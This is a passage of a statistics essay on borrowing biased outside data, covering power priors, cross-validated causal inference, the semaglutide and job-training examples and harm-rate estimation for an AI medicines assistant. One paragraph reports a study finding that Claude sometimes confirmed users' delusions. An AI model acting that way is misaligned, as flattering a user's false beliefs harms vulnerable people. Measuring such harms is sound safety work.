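McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, found a similar flatness in a simpler problem with a single data set. They raised its whole likelihood to a power and checked how well the model predicted new observations. In moderate and large samples, a wide range of powers gave practically the same predictions. In small samples, leave-one-out cross-validation tended to pick an extreme, ignoring either the data or the prior. Their problem had no second, biased source, so the power could not pull the estimate towards a wrong value as η can with the claims. But when two sources agree, the choice of η may largely reflect noise here too.

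The score also does not match the purpose of the analysis, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. The ELPD measures how well a model predicts the whole record, while the analyst wants only the drug's effect. If outcomes were more variable in the claims than in the trial, η would be lower even if the claims gave exactly the right effect. The claims might also help to predict most of each record, and so produce a high η, even if they gave the wrong effect. Lin and colleagues advise leaving out characteristics that do not help to predict treatment or outcome, which reduces the problem without removing it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*, cross-validate the quantity of interest instead.

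### Two simulations with different hidden factors

Lin and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true effect. Each dataset had 500 trial patients and 1,000 observational ones. In the observational data, a hidden factor, such as access to good healthcare, raised both the chance of treatment and the outcome. They varied this factor's strength, ω, and simulated each setting 500 times.

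| Strength of hidden factor (ω) | Mean η | Borrowed sample size | Fall in mean squared error | Coverage of 95% interval | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 800 | 54% | 95% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 690 | 43% | 94% | 91% |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 470 | 26% | 91% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 270 | 14% | 92% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 130 | 10% | 94% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 80 | 1% | 93% | 72% |
| Trial alone | 0 | 0 | – | 94% | 57% |

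The table shows results for the drug's average effect. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true effect, and power is how often the analysis detects an effect that exists.

As one would hope, the mean η falls from 0.80 to 0.08 as the confounding grows, and the mean squared error never rises above that of the trial alone. The subgroup estimates also improve, which was the original motivation. With no confounding, the error for patients without obesity falls by 63%, and the power to detect an effect in them rises from 18% to 31%.

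Coverage ranged from 91% to 98% across settings. With 500 repetitions, an estimate of a true 95% coverage would vary by about one percentage point by chance, so the drop to 91% is probably real. The drop occurs at ω = 0.4, where the bias is large enough to matter but the method still borrows the equivalent of 470 patients. Stronger confounding lowers coverage less because the score detects it.

The power figures are harder to trust. At ω = 1, the error is almost the same as for the trial alone, but power is 72% instead of 57%. Eighty extra patients would raise power to only about 63%. The rest of the increase probably comes from bias, because the hidden factor exaggerates the drug's effect and makes a significant result more likely. For the same reason, power is higher at ω = 0.3 than with no confounding. The same bias would produce false positives if the drug had no effect, but the published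 table doesn't include a setting where the true effect is zero.

This simulation also made the confounding fairly easy to detect. In Lin and colleagues' formulas, the hidden factor changes the observational outcomes overall, as well as the comparison between treated and untreated patients. At ω = 1, it raises the average observational outcome by 0.5 and the variance from 1 to 1.25, but doesn't affect the trial outcomes. A score based on the whole record can detect those changes and lower η even if it can hardly detect the error in the drug's effect.

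The same three statisticians, Lin, Tarp and Evans, later ran a harder test in *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (2024). They compared their method with several others on 300 simulated data sets per setting, each with 300 trial patients and 1,200 observational ones. This time the hidden factor affected outcomes in both the trial and the observational data, and they varied how strongly it influenced who got treated. As a result, noisier outcomes no longer revealed which data sets were biased.

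With no bias, the power likelihood did very well, and its intervals were almost 45% shorter than the trial's own. In the worst settings, fewer than 60% of its 95% intervals contained the true effect. The review puts the "danger zone" for these methods at a bias of roughly two to five standard deviations of the trial's estimate. Below that range, the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. Above it, the conflict is clear enough that the methods fall back on the trial. Methods that gained more when the data were unbiased also did worse in the danger zone.

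Predictive fit seems to guard well against confounding that shows up throughout the data, but poorly against confounding that shows up only in the comparison of interest. An analyst with real data can't tell from the score which kind is present.

### What pushed semaglutide over the significance line

For the real application, Lin and colleagues used target trial emulation, which means they built a group of claims patients as similar as possible to the trial's. They applied the trial's entry criteria to a US insurance database, used the same recruitment period, and required complete records of five laboratory measurements. Follow-up began on the day each patient started a DPP-4 inhibitor, an older type of diabetes drug. After removing patients unlike anyone in the trial, they matched the remaining 3,968 one to one with trial patients.

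None of these claims patients took semaglutide, so they served only as extra members of the untreated group. The analysis estimated the difference between the two groups in the risk of a major cardiovascular event within a year.

| Analysis | Difference in one-year risk (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trial alone, unadjusted | −1.32 | −2.71 to 0.06 |
| Trial alone, adjusted for patient characteristics | −1.24 | −2.55 to 0.06 |
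| Trial plus untreated claims patients | −1.36 | −2.42 to −0.23 |
| Trial plus treated and untreated claims patients | −1.33 | −2.41 to −0.19 |

Adding the untreated patients from the claims data hardly changed the estimate, but it narrowed the interval by about 20%. The interval no longer included zero, so the benefit became statistically significant.

With the estimate at −1.32, an interval 5% narrower would have excluded zero. Adjusting the trial for patient characteristics did make the interval about 5% narrower, but it also moved the estimate slightly towards zero, so the interval still included zero. Small choices like this matter when the interval ends so close to zero. *Case study of semaglutide and cardiovascular outcomes* (Dang, Fong and colleagues, 2023) analysed the same trial without outside data and got an interval from −2.60 to 0.00. It counted deaths from any cause because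 the claims do not record causes of death.

The more important question is how much bias in the claims would undo the result. No borrowed patient took semaglutide, so the claims help only by making the estimated event rate without the drug more precise. If the two arms of the trial contributed about equally to the uncertainty of the adjusted estimate, the published intervals imply that the claims supplied roughly 60% of the information about that rate. The corrected interval would then reach zero again if the claims rate were only about 0.4 percentage points too high.

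A bias of that size is quite possible. The trial's own untreated rate has a standard error of nearly 0.5 points by the same rough calculation, so neither the ELPD nor any other comparison with the trial could reliably detect an error of 0.4. The significant result therefore depends on a judgement that the matching was accurate to within a few tenths of a point. That judgement may well be right, but there were reasons for the rates to differ. The outcome was missing for about 16% of the claims patients, against 0.3% in the trial, and Lin and colleagues had to fill in the gaps statistically. The trial had also excluded recent users of DPP-4 inhibitors, the drugs that defined the claims group, so the comparison assumes that those drugs do not affect heart risk. Dang and colleagues, who selected their claims patients in a similar way, say that other evidence supports this assumption.

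The analysis that included treated claims patients gave a similar answer, with an average η of 0.6, but it introduced new problems. Few Americans in the database were using semaglutide before 2019, so Lin and colleagues had to widen the period. Some of the follow-up therefore fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, and infection raises the risk of cardiovascular events. The first semaglutide approved in the US was also an injection, whereas the trial tested a tablet. The agreement between the two analyses is mildly encouraging, though both rely on the same trial and database.

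Dang and colleagues also used that trial and database, with a method that estimates the bias from the data and can leave out the outside patients entirely. It included them in 84% of its cross-validation splits and estimated a risk difference of −1.53 points, with an interval from −2.75 to −0.30. This is only limited confirmation, because the interval was just 6% or so narrower than the trial's own, and most of its move away from zero came from a shift in the estimate. Dang and colleagues say the shift could reflect chance, a slightly different population or leftover bias.

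They also tested their method on simulated data modelled on the two sources. When bias exaggerated the drug's benefit, the method's coverage never fell below 92.9%, whereas coverage from simply pooling all the data fell to 12.3%. They conclude that no such design can both improve on the trial alone and guarantee correct coverage whatever the bias. They also name as a limitation that they planned the analysis after PIONEER 6 had ended. Researchers producing evidence for a regulator should fix every design choice before estimating any effect, especially when a 5% change in the interval's width can change the main conclusion.

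Nikolakopoulos, a statistician who works with the Dutch medicines regulator but was giving his own views, says regulators are wary of combining trials with other data, although he thinks this is changing. He says it is essential to check the false positive rate before using such methods for confirmation.

A larger randomised trial, SOUL, has since tested the drug directly. McGuire, Marx and colleagues, in *Oral Semaglutide and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Type 2 Diabetes*, followed 9,650 patients for about four years on average. There were 3.1 events per 100 patients a year on semaglutide and 3.7 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.77 to 0.96, so semaglutide does prevent cardiovascular events in people like these.

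The claims analysis therefore got the direction right. Its estimate of 1.36 points in the first year was more than twice the yearly difference of about 0.6 in SOUL, although the trials enrolled somewhat different patients and the two measures are not identical. A difference of 0.6 lies inside both the interval from the combined data and the wider interval from PIONEER 6 alone. SOUL confirms the benefit but does not show that borrowing from the claims improved the estimate. Testing the method itself would require many such pairs of predictions and later trials.

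### Sharing an effect and sharing a level

The formal assumption about the claims data concerns only the drug's effect, but the analysis with untreated claims patients also required their risk without the drug to match that of similar trial patients. In their review, Lin and colleagues distinguish strong comparability, where people with the same characteristics have the same average outcome under each treatment in both sources, from weak comparability, where only the difference between treatments is the same. Borrowing untreated patients this way needs the strong form, at least for the untreated outcome.

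Even when the outside data include both treatments, the model may share more than the treatment effect. In the version Lin and colleagues describe in an appendix to the review, the pooled model includes the average outcome without treatment. A difference in that average between the sources can then lower η or distort the estimate, even though the weak assumption permits such a difference. An analyst who wants to share only the effect has to give each source its own baseline. *Bayesian fusion forests for heterogeneous treatment effects on survival* (2026) warns that a naive analysis can mistake a baseline difference between trial and real-world patients for a treatment effect, and proposes a model that allows for such differences.

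The distinction matters for language models because a single model's harm rate is a level, with no untreated group to subtract, so anything that raises or lowers the log's rate also shifts the estimate. A large enough log can also supply nearly all the information about a harm rate, as the fully pooled estimate for the Welsh users showed. In the semaglutide analysis, by contrast, even perfect knowledge of the untreated rate would have narrowed the interval by only about 30%, because the chance error in the treated group would have remained.

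Flagging errors distort a comparison between two versions of a model less than they distort a single version's rate. The flagging process in the Welsh example catches 80% of real harms and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 200. Suppose the true harm rate was 1.0% for the previous version and is 0.5% for the current one. The rates in the log would be about 1.30% and 0.90%. The current version's rate would be too high by 0.4 points, or 80% of its true value. But the difference between the versions would be 0.4 points instead of 0.5, an error of a fifth, because false alarms add about 0.5 points to both rates and so mostly cancel out.

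Whether an effect carries over also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If a log misses half of all harms for both versions and has no false alarms, the difference in rates is half its true value, but the ratio is correct. If the log's only error is to add the same number of false alarms to both, the difference is correct and the ratio is wrong. The developer therefore needs some knowledge of the log's errors before deciding whether to share the difference or the ratio.

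A difference between versions can still help to estimate a level if there is a trusted starting point. If a large trusted evaluation had put the previous version's rate at 1.0%, the developer could subtract the log's difference of 0.4 points and estimate 0.6% for the current version, which is much closer to the true 0.5% than the log's own 0.9%. This assumes that similar people used the two versions for similar questions. If more cautious users switched to the new version first, the log would show an improvement that came from the users, not the model. But a developer with only 400 trusted conversations for a rare group probably never had a large evaluation of the previous version either. In that case the log's level itself has to be close to right, and the developer has to choose η to allow for every reason it might not be.

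## Job-training data and cross-validating only the quantity of interest

A score based on the whole record can favour a model that predicts patients well but gets the drug's effect wrong. Lin and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their ELPD rule. Yang and colleagues score each candidate weight only on the effect the analyst wants to know, a method they call cross-validated causal inference (CVCI). In the December 2026 revision of their paper, they test it on a famous economics data set in which the outside data look almost nothing like the trial data.

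### Trainees and survey respondents

In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme gave up to a year of job training to people with very poor prospects, including former drug users, ex-offenders and school dropouts. It chose trainees at random, so comparing them with the people it turned away (the controls) gives a trustworthy estimate of the effect on earnings. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the controls with people from national surveys and found that the statistical adjustments then in use mostly failed to recover the experimental estimate. Dehejia and Wahba later narrowed the data to 185 male trainees and 260 male controls whose 1974 earnings were known, and most later studies use this version.

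The 260 controls earned about $4,600 on average in 1978, and the trainees earned about $1,800 more. The outside data cover 2,490 men from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), who earned about $21,600 on average. Comparing the trainees with these men suggests that the training reduced earnings by $15,200. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) shows how different the controls and the PSID men were before the training began. The average control was 25 years old and had earned about $1,300 in 1975, and 15% of the controls were married. The average PSID man was 35 and had earned about $19,100, and 87% were married. Comparing the trainees with 15,922 men from a second survey, the Current Population Survey (CPS), suggests a loss of $8,500.

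LaLonde also found that goodness-of-fit tests were little help in identifying the models that came close to the experimental answer. In 1989, Heckman and Hotz proposed specification tests to screen out bad models. According to Imbens and Xu, these tests could eliminate the worst models but gave no clear way to choose among the many that fitted well and rested on different assumptions.

### Scoring only the effect

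CVCI is easiest to follow when there are no patient or worker characteristics to adjust for and the aim is to estimate one average, such as what the trainees would have earned without training. The combined estimate is

estimate(λ) = (1 − λ) × trial mean + λ × survey mean,

where λ (lambda) is a weight between 0 and 1. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the trial data at random into K equal parts, called folds, often five. Leave the survey whole.
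2. For each candidate λ, combine the survey with all the folds except one. Square the difference between this estimate and the mean of the missing fold.
3. Repeat for every fold, average the squared differences, and choose the λ with the smallest average.
4. Recompute the estimate with that λ, using all the data.

In symbols, the quantity to minimise is

CV(λ) = average over k of [mean of fold k − ((1 − λ) × mean of the other folds + λ × survey mean)]².

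Yang and colleagues derive the answer exactly. Let d be the gap between the survey mean and the trial mean, and let S be the average squared distance of the fold means from the trial mean. Then

chosen λ = K × S ÷ ((K − 1)² × d² + S), or 1 if this exceeds 1.

A large S means the trial's own estimate is noisy and shifts weight towards the survey, while a large d shifts weight towards the trial. On average, S is K − 1 times the squared standard error of the trial mean. With five folds, λ is therefore about 0.14 when the gap is three standard errors, 0.29 when it is two, and 1 when it is one or less, in which case the rule replaces the trial's mean with the survey's.

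The two control groups differ by $17,000. The standard error of the trial's estimated effect is about $660, and the standard error of the control mean alone must be smaller, so the formula gives a λ below 0.002. Yang and colleagues also found λ at or very near zero in every random split. The rule therefore rejects a grossly biased source without anyone having to say in advance how large the bias might be.

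For a single rate, λ corresponds to a discount factor η. With n trusted runs and N log records, a power prior gives the log a weight of ηN/(n + ηN) in the pooled rate. Setting this weight equal to λ and solving gives η.

### Adjusting before discounting

When the records include age, schooling, past earnings and so on, the method fits a regression to the trainees and survey men together, and pulls its estimate of the training effect towards the trial's. For each λ it minimises

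(1 − λ) × (effect − trial estimate)² + λ × average squared prediction error in the survey data.

The method still chooses λ by comparing only the effect with the held-out folds. After adjustment for nine characteristics, including earnings and employment in 1974 and 1975, the average λ for the PSID rose from almost zero to 0.77.

The survey supplied much less than 77% of the answer. The trial alone gave an adjusted effect of $1,671, the survey comparison gave $4, and the combined estimate was $1,282, which is less than a quarter of the way from the first to the second. λ weights the survey's loss, which depends only weakly on the training effect because so few of the men in the survey are trainees. The algebra gives the survey a share of λv/(1 − λ + λv) in the estimate, where v is the variance in who got training that the other characteristics don't explain. In the unadjusted CPS comparison,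 185 of 16,107 men are trainees, so v is about 0.011, and the average λ of 0.3 gives the survey a share of only about 0.5%. A developer who reports λ from such a model should therefore also report how far the estimate moved.

The adjusted PSID result was also no more precise than the trial. Its bootstrap standard deviation, which measures how much the estimate varies across resamples of the data, was $708, compared with $666 for the trial alone. With the CPS, the standard deviation was $628, 6% lower than the trial's.

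Adjustment still has to come before discounting, because discounting reduces the weight on an estimate without changing the estimate itself. Adjustment moved the PSID estimate from −$15,205 to $4, which no choice of λ could have done. Without adjustment, the best choice of λ would have given the survey no weight.

The same applies to the Welsh log. Suppose that 2% of conversations about children's doses end in harm and 0.2% of other conversations do, and that the log's rate of 0.9% is too high only because 39% of its conversations are about children's doses, against 17% in the target group. Reweighting the log to the target group's mix of topics would lower its rate to 0.5%, whereas discounting would leave it centred on 0.9%.

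Recent medical methods use the same order. *CARB* (2026), a method for borrowing control patients from outside a trial, first reweights those patients to resemble the trial's and then uses a prior to express the remaining doubt about each source. *Improving operating characteristics of clinical trials by augmenting control arm* (2026) also reweights first, then applies separate exponents to the parts of the likelihood that concern the mean and the variance. Separate exponents wouldn't help with a yes-or-no harm, because its rate determines its variance. One reason Chen and colleagues give for matching patients, even when the prior already discounts outside data, is that a prior may discount too much and lose the benefit of borrowing.

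But incomplete adjustment can be worse than none. Yang and colleagues simulated data from models fitted to the real records, so they knew the true effect. The trial alone had a typical error (root mean squared error) of about $647.

| Survey | Adjusted for | Bias of survey estimate | Bias in trial standard errors | Typical error of CVCI | Change from trial alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSID | Nothing | −$16,978 | 26 | $652 | +1% |
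| CPS | Nothing | −$10,258 | 16 | $655 | +1% |
| PSID | 1975 earnings | −$2,318 | 3.6 | $748 | +16% |
| CPS | 1975 earnings | −$1,802 | 2.8 | $768 | +19% |
| PSID | All nine characteristics | −$1,656 | 2.6 | $734 | +14% |
| CPS | All nine characteristics | −$575 | 0.9 | $617 | −5% |

With no adjustment, the bias is so obvious that the method ignores the survey and loses almost no accuracy. Adjusting for 1975 earnings removes most of the bias, but the remaining bias is between two and five standard errors, the range that Lin and colleagues called the danger zone, so the method borrows from a source that is still badly biased. Only the CPS with full adjustment is accurate enough to help.

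An analyst without a trial to compare against would struggle to tell these cases apart. Imbens and Xu applied a range of modern adjustment methods to the PSID data, and the estimates ran from $4 to $2,420. Restricting the comparison to similar men brought the estimates closer together, but they were all negative, while the experimental estimate for the same kind of men was $306. (The standard errors were large enough for chance to explain the difference.)

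They also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none can exist. Training could not have changed what the men earned in 1975, before it began. Yet every adjustment method found a large negative "effect" on 1975 earnings, even among similar men. The groups therefore differed in some important way that the recorded characteristics used in the test did not capture. Imbens and Xu mention that an unrecorded factor such as perseverance could be responsible. A developer could similarly check whether the people who later switched to a new model already had a different harm rate on the old one.

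*Feasible Fusion* (2026) argues that adding a trial loss to a survey loss, as CVCI does, can sacrifice a valid effect estimate for better predictions, and that tuning the weight to prevent this leaves an estimate based on little more than the trial. It proposes making the trial a constraint that the fitted model must satisfy and using the survey data only to help estimate everything else. CVCI partly answers the objection by choosing λ based on the effect alone. But for any λ above zero, the survey's prediction errors still influence the estimate, as the table shows.

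### What the error guarantee covers

Yang and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, the expected squared error of their estimate is at most

C ÷ (number of trial participants),

however biased the outside data are. The constant C doesn't depend on the size of the bias. Full pooling has no such protection, since its error grows without limit as the bias does.

The guarantee concerns how fast the error shrinks as the trial grows. The trial alone achieves the same rate, possibly with a smaller constant, so the combined estimate can satisfy the guarantee and still be worse than the trial-only estimate. The paper also proves that no method with this protection can achieve a faster rate, even if the outside data happen to be unbiased. A developer's hundred thousand logged conversations can therefore reduce the error by some factor, but they can't replace growth in the trusted evaluation.

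A separate result gives a condition that guarantees CVCI beats either source alone. If the two means are equally precise and there are five folds, a bias of up to 0.14 standard errors meets this condition. The condition can't hold when the log is far larger than the evaluation, as in the Welsh example. CVCI may still help in that case, but the result doesn't prove it.

In the simulations, borrowing helped up to a bias of roughly one standard error of the trial estimate. CVCI's mean squared error was 10% to 35% lower than the trial's when the bias was about 0.8 standard errors, roughly equal at 1.2, and 1.2 to 1.8 times as large at about 2. Most of the other ways of combining the data did even worse at a bias of about 2.

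Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, explain why some loss is unavoidable. These methods estimate the bias from the gap between the two sources. That gap includes all the chance error in the trial, so when the sources are independent, the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the effect. No rule for combining the two estimates can beat the trial at every possible bias. Oberst and colleagues recommend comparing rules by their "bias threshold", the largest bias at which a rule still improves on the trial. Most of the rules in their main simulation did worst when the bias was three to five standard errors.

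Oberst and colleagues also propose a simpler weight, which for a very large log is s²/(d² + s²), where d is the gap between the two rates and s is the standard error of the rate from the trusted runs. When the gap is one standard error, this rule gives the log half the weight, while five-fold CVCI typically gives it all the weight. The simpler rule gives the log all the weight only when the two rates agree exactly. That is an advantage for a safety estimate, because two lucky or unlucky trusted runs can easily produce a small gap.

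*Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (2021) supports Dang and colleagues' warning about the coverage of confidence intervals. It shows that an estimate can adapt almost optimally to a bias of unknown size, but a confidence interval generally cannot without some knowledge of that size. The newer method in *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) also chooses its weights by validation and has a guarantee relative to using the trial alone. Its error never exceeded the trial's on the benchmarks, which is encouraging, but benchmarks cover only some of the biases a developer might meet.

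### Two harms in five folds

The choice of λ can also depend on how the trial is split. With all nine characteristics and the PSID, λ averaged 0.8 across random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With a very similar set of characteristics, the estimated effect had a standard deviation of $264 across splits, about 40% of the trial's standard error. Yang and colleagues average over 5,000 splits, which removes this source of noise but not the uncertainty from having only one small trial.

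Small trials occasionally produce much larger errors. In simulations with 50 trial participants and a very large bias, λ exceeded 0.1 in only a few of 5,000 runs, but those runs greatly increased the average squared error.

The problem is easiest to see when harms are rare. Suppose the developer randomly divides the 400 Welsh test conversations into five folds of 80. If the two harms fall in different folds, which happens about 80% of the time, the formula gives λ = 0.64 and an estimated harm rate of 0.76%. This is equivalent to an η of about 0.007, or roughly 700 borrowed runs. If both harms fall in the same fold, S is larger, λ is 1, and the estimate is the log's rate of 0.90%. The two cases differ only in how the conversations were split. Leaving out one conversation at a time avoids the random split and gives λ = 0.78, but that figure still depends on just two harms.

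If the pharmacists had found no harms, every fold would have a rate of zero and S would be zero too. The formula would then set λ to 0 and estimate the harm rate as exactly 0%, because it estimates the evaluation's chance error from the differences between folds. To use the rule for rare harms, a developer would have to estimate the chance error with a model such as the Beta-binomial, which still allows for some harm after 400 runs without any.

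## A one-in-a-thousand harm and the limit on what a biased log is worth

Most of the rules so far judge the log's bias by comparing the log with the trusted data, which contain too few harms to show the bias clearly. A simpler problem is how much weight the log should get if the developer already knew its bias. The solution shows that any biased log has a limited value, however many records it holds.

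AI companies typically find harms in their logs at rates near one in a thousand. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They found severe "reality distortion potential", such as the model confirming a user's delusion, in 0.076% of them. With roughly 1,140 such conversations, the chance error is about 3% of the rate. The error from misclassification could easily be larger. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, but that could be true even if the classifier often mistook moderate cases for severe ones.

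Suppose the developer of the medicines assistant now looks at a rarer harm, such as recommending a lethal combination of drugs, with a true rate of 0.1% among the Welsh-speaking users. The developer again has 400 trusted runs and 100,000 log records. The trusted runs will contain 0.4 harms on average, and there is a 67% chance that they will contain none.

### Weighing bias against chance error

Let n be the number of trusted runs, N₀ the number of log records and σ² the variance of one observation, which is p(1 − p) for a harm with rate p. The trusted rate has variance σ²/n and no bias. The log's rate has variance σ²/N₀ and bias b. If the log counts as E trusted runs, the combined estimate is

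(n × trusted rate + E × log rate) ÷ (n + E),

and its mean squared error is

[nσ² + E²(σ²/N₀ + b²)] ÷ (n + E)².

To find the best E, set the derivative to zero. The terms in E² cancel, which leaves nE(σ²/N₀ + b²) = nσ². Dividing by n and rearranging gives

1/E = 1/N₀ + b²/σ².

E doesn't depend on n, the number of trusted runs the developer already has, because it is the number of trusted runs that would have the same mean squared error as the log. The combined estimate is as accurate as n + E trusted runs would be. Wang and Tiwari (2024), in *A Bayesian Bootstrap Approach for Dynamic Borrowing for Minimizing Mean Squared Error*, derive an equivalent weight for trials that borrow control patients.

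However large the log grows, E can't exceed σ²/b². For a rare harm, σ² is almost equal to p. If the log's error is a fraction f of the true rate, then b = fp and the cap is about 1/(f²p) runs, which would contain 1/f² harms on average. A log with a 100% error is worth at most about as much as a trusted evaluation large enough to find one harm on average. With a 50% error, the equivalent evaluation would find four harms, and with a 10% error, a hundred. These figures are the same for a one-in-a-thousand harm and a one-in-a-million harm.

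The formula uses b², so it ignores the direction of the bias. A developer who knew that the log's estimate was 0.1 points too high would do better to subtract 0.1 points than to discount the log. Discounting is for cases where the developer has some idea how large the error is but can't correct it.

### The same limit under log-loss

*The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (Reznik, 2026) derives a similar law from a different measure of error. Log-loss is the ELPD score with the sign reversed, so lower is better. A forecaster predicts each trusted run in turn from the discounted log and the earlier trusted runs. The error is the forecaster's expected total log-loss over the evaluation, minus that of a forecaster who knows the true rate.

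Let d be the number of parameters in the model, which is 1 for a single harm rate. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the log from the target, in nats (natural-log units) per record:

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

where q is the log's underlying rate. Leaving out terms that don't involve η, the cost is

(d/2) × ln(n/(ηN₀)) + ηN₀D + ηd/2.

The first term is the loss from what the forecaster still has to learn from the trusted runs. It falls as the log is given more weight, by about 0.35 nats per parameter for each doubling of the borrowed sample size. The second term is the loss from bias, since every borrowed run pulls the forecast towards the log's rate and adds D nats. The third term comes from chance error in the log. Any model fitted to a sample describes that sample better than the true distribution does, by d/2 nats on average, and the discount scales down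 this excess too.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

η* = d/(2N₀D + d), or equivalently 1/E = 1/N₀ + 2D/d.

As the log grows, the borrowed size approaches a cap of d/(2D). At the cap, one more borrowed run would reduce the learning loss by d/(2E) nats and add an equal amount of bias, D nats. When the gap is small, 2D is close to b²/σ² for a yes-or-no harm, so the two derivations nearly agree.

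### What 100,000 records are worth

The table applies both formulas to a true rate of 0.1%.

| Log's rate | Best η (log-loss) | Borrowed sample size (log-loss) | Cap for an unlimited log (log-loss) | Borrowed sample size (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (half the true rate) | 0.032 | 3,150 | 3,260 | 3,840 |
| 0.15% (1.5 times) | 0.044 | 4,410 | 4,620 | 3,840 |
| 0.2% (2 times) | 0.013 | 1,280 | 1,290 | 990 |
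| 0.3% (3 times) | 0.004 | 380 | 385 | 250 |
| 1% (10 times) | 0.0004 | 36 | 36 | 12 |

The first two logs are both wrong by 0.05 points, and squared error penalizes them equally. The lower log is worth less under log-loss, which penalizes underestimating the harm rate more than overestimating it by the same amount.

If a harm occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a classifier that catches every case but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would report about 0.2%, double the true rate. The flagging process in the earlier example would report about 0.58% for this rarer harm, and the log would be worth about 93 trusted runs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably. OpenAI has to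 accept some false positives to catch enough of the real cases.

The log's rate would have to be within about 10% of the true rate for its 100,000 records to be worth even 50,000 unbiased ones. Few developers could defend that claim for a harm this rare.

### A tiny discount factor can still be useful

The log whose harm rate is twice the true rate adds 1,280 borrowed runs to the developer's 400 at its best η of 0.013. Suppose the pharmacists find no harms in their 400 runs. With the Jeffreys prior and no borrowing, the 95% interval for the harm rate runs from almost zero to 0.63%. Adding the discounted log narrows the interval to between 0.04% and 0.44%. At full weight, the interval would be 0.17% to 0.23%, which excludes the true rate of 0.1%.

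If that log grew from 100,000 to ten million records, the best η would fall to 0.00013 and the borrowed sample size would rise only from 1,280 to 1,290. Reznik therefore considers the normalised power prior's collapse towards η = 0 correct when large samples disagree, although its failure to reach 1 when the sources agree is a real loss. Halving the log's error would help the developer much more than adding records, because it would roughly quadruple the cap on the borrowed size. If relabelling a sample let the developer reduce the log's rate from 2 times the true rate to 1.5 times, the borrowed size would rise from 1,280 to 4,410.

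Discounting the whole log to the weight of 1,000 records is more accurate than drawing 1,000 records at random and counting them in full, though a developer might prefer the random subset because it is easier to explain. If the log's rate is 0.2%, a random 1,000 records contain two flagged harms on average but could easily contain none or four, whereas the discounted log adds almost exactly two every time. Combined with the 400 trusted runs, the random subset gives a typical error of about 0.13 percentage points, against 0.09 for the discounted log and 0.16 for the trusted runs alone. In Reznik's analysis, the advantage of discounting over the best subset approaches half a nat per parameter as the log grows.

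This result applies only to subsets with the same bias as the full log. Choosing the records that most resemble the target, as Chen and colleagues did with the zidovudine patients, can reduce the bias and raise the cap.

η only needs to be roughly right. Using c times the best value adds (d/2)(c − 1 − ln c) nats to the loss over the whole evaluation. That is about 0.15 nats per parameter if η is twice the best value, and about 0.10 if it is half. An added loss of 0.15 nats lowers the probability that the model assigns to the full set of trusted results by about 14%.

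Reznik concludes that an order-of-magnitude estimate of D is enough. That is somewhat generous, because setting η ten times too large loses 3.3 nats, compared with 0.7 for setting it ten times too small. D also grows roughly with the square of the gap, so a modest error in the log's rate produces a large error in η. A developer who believes the log's rate is 1.5 times too high when it is 2 times too high will set η about 3.5 times too large. When in doubt, it is better to choose the smaller η.

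### Evidence from text compression

The only large test of the law on real data comes from text compression. A compression program predicts the next character of a text and saves space when it predicts well. Programmers often train it first on other texts, which may not resemble the one it has to compress. Reznik (2026), in *Optimal Weighting of Training Data in Adaptive Coding*, applies the same formula to this problem, using ten English texts that included novels, a play and technical papers. Reznik compressed each text in turn, using the other nine, 2.4 to 3.1 million characters in total, as training data.

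The best borrowed size was only 420 to 650 characters. Ignoring the training data gave an average length 0.0048 bits per character above the minimum possible for a program that looks only at how often each character occurs. Counting the data in full gave an excess of 0.11 bits per character, about 23 times as much. The best discounting method cut the excess by 22.7% compared with ignoring the data.

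The test supports the law under the conditions for which Reznik derived it. The texts to be compressed were between 53,000 and 769,000 characters long, and only a few hundred characters were borrowed. In the Welsh evaluation, by contrast, the borrowed data outnumber the trusted data.

### Four hundred runs are too few for the theorem

Reznik's general proof assumes that the borrowed sample is large, but small relative to the trusted sample. With 1,280 borrowed runs and 400 trusted ones, the second condition fails. It will usually fail when trusted evaluations are scarce, unless the log is so biased that there is little to borrow.

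Reznik proves a second theorem for multinomial data, where each outcome falls into one of a fixed set of categories, such as harm and no harm. It holds for any ratio of borrowed to trusted data, including a small evaluation beside a large borrowed sample. Reznik calls this analysis exact, but the theorem still requires the borrowed sample size to grow and leaves some error terms, which were small in numerical checks. Those checks used 4,096 current observations and rates between 20% and 50%, and the best η was within 2% to 11% of the formula's value. With rare harms, even 1,280 borrowed records contain only about 2.6 flagged harms.

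The Beta-binomial model allows a direct check for 400 runs and a true rate of 0.1%. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, ignoring the log costs 3.0 nats. The costs of using it are:

| Log's rate | Cost at the formula's η (nats) | Cost at full weight (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 0.15% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.2% | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.3% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 1.41 | 2.70 |

In every row, using the log at full weight is better than leaving it out, although the advantage is small when the log is ten times too high. Full weight also beats the formula's η when the log is 1.5 to 3 times too high. These results are the opposite of what Reznik warns, which is that a large, mismatched data set at full weight is far worse than no extra data.

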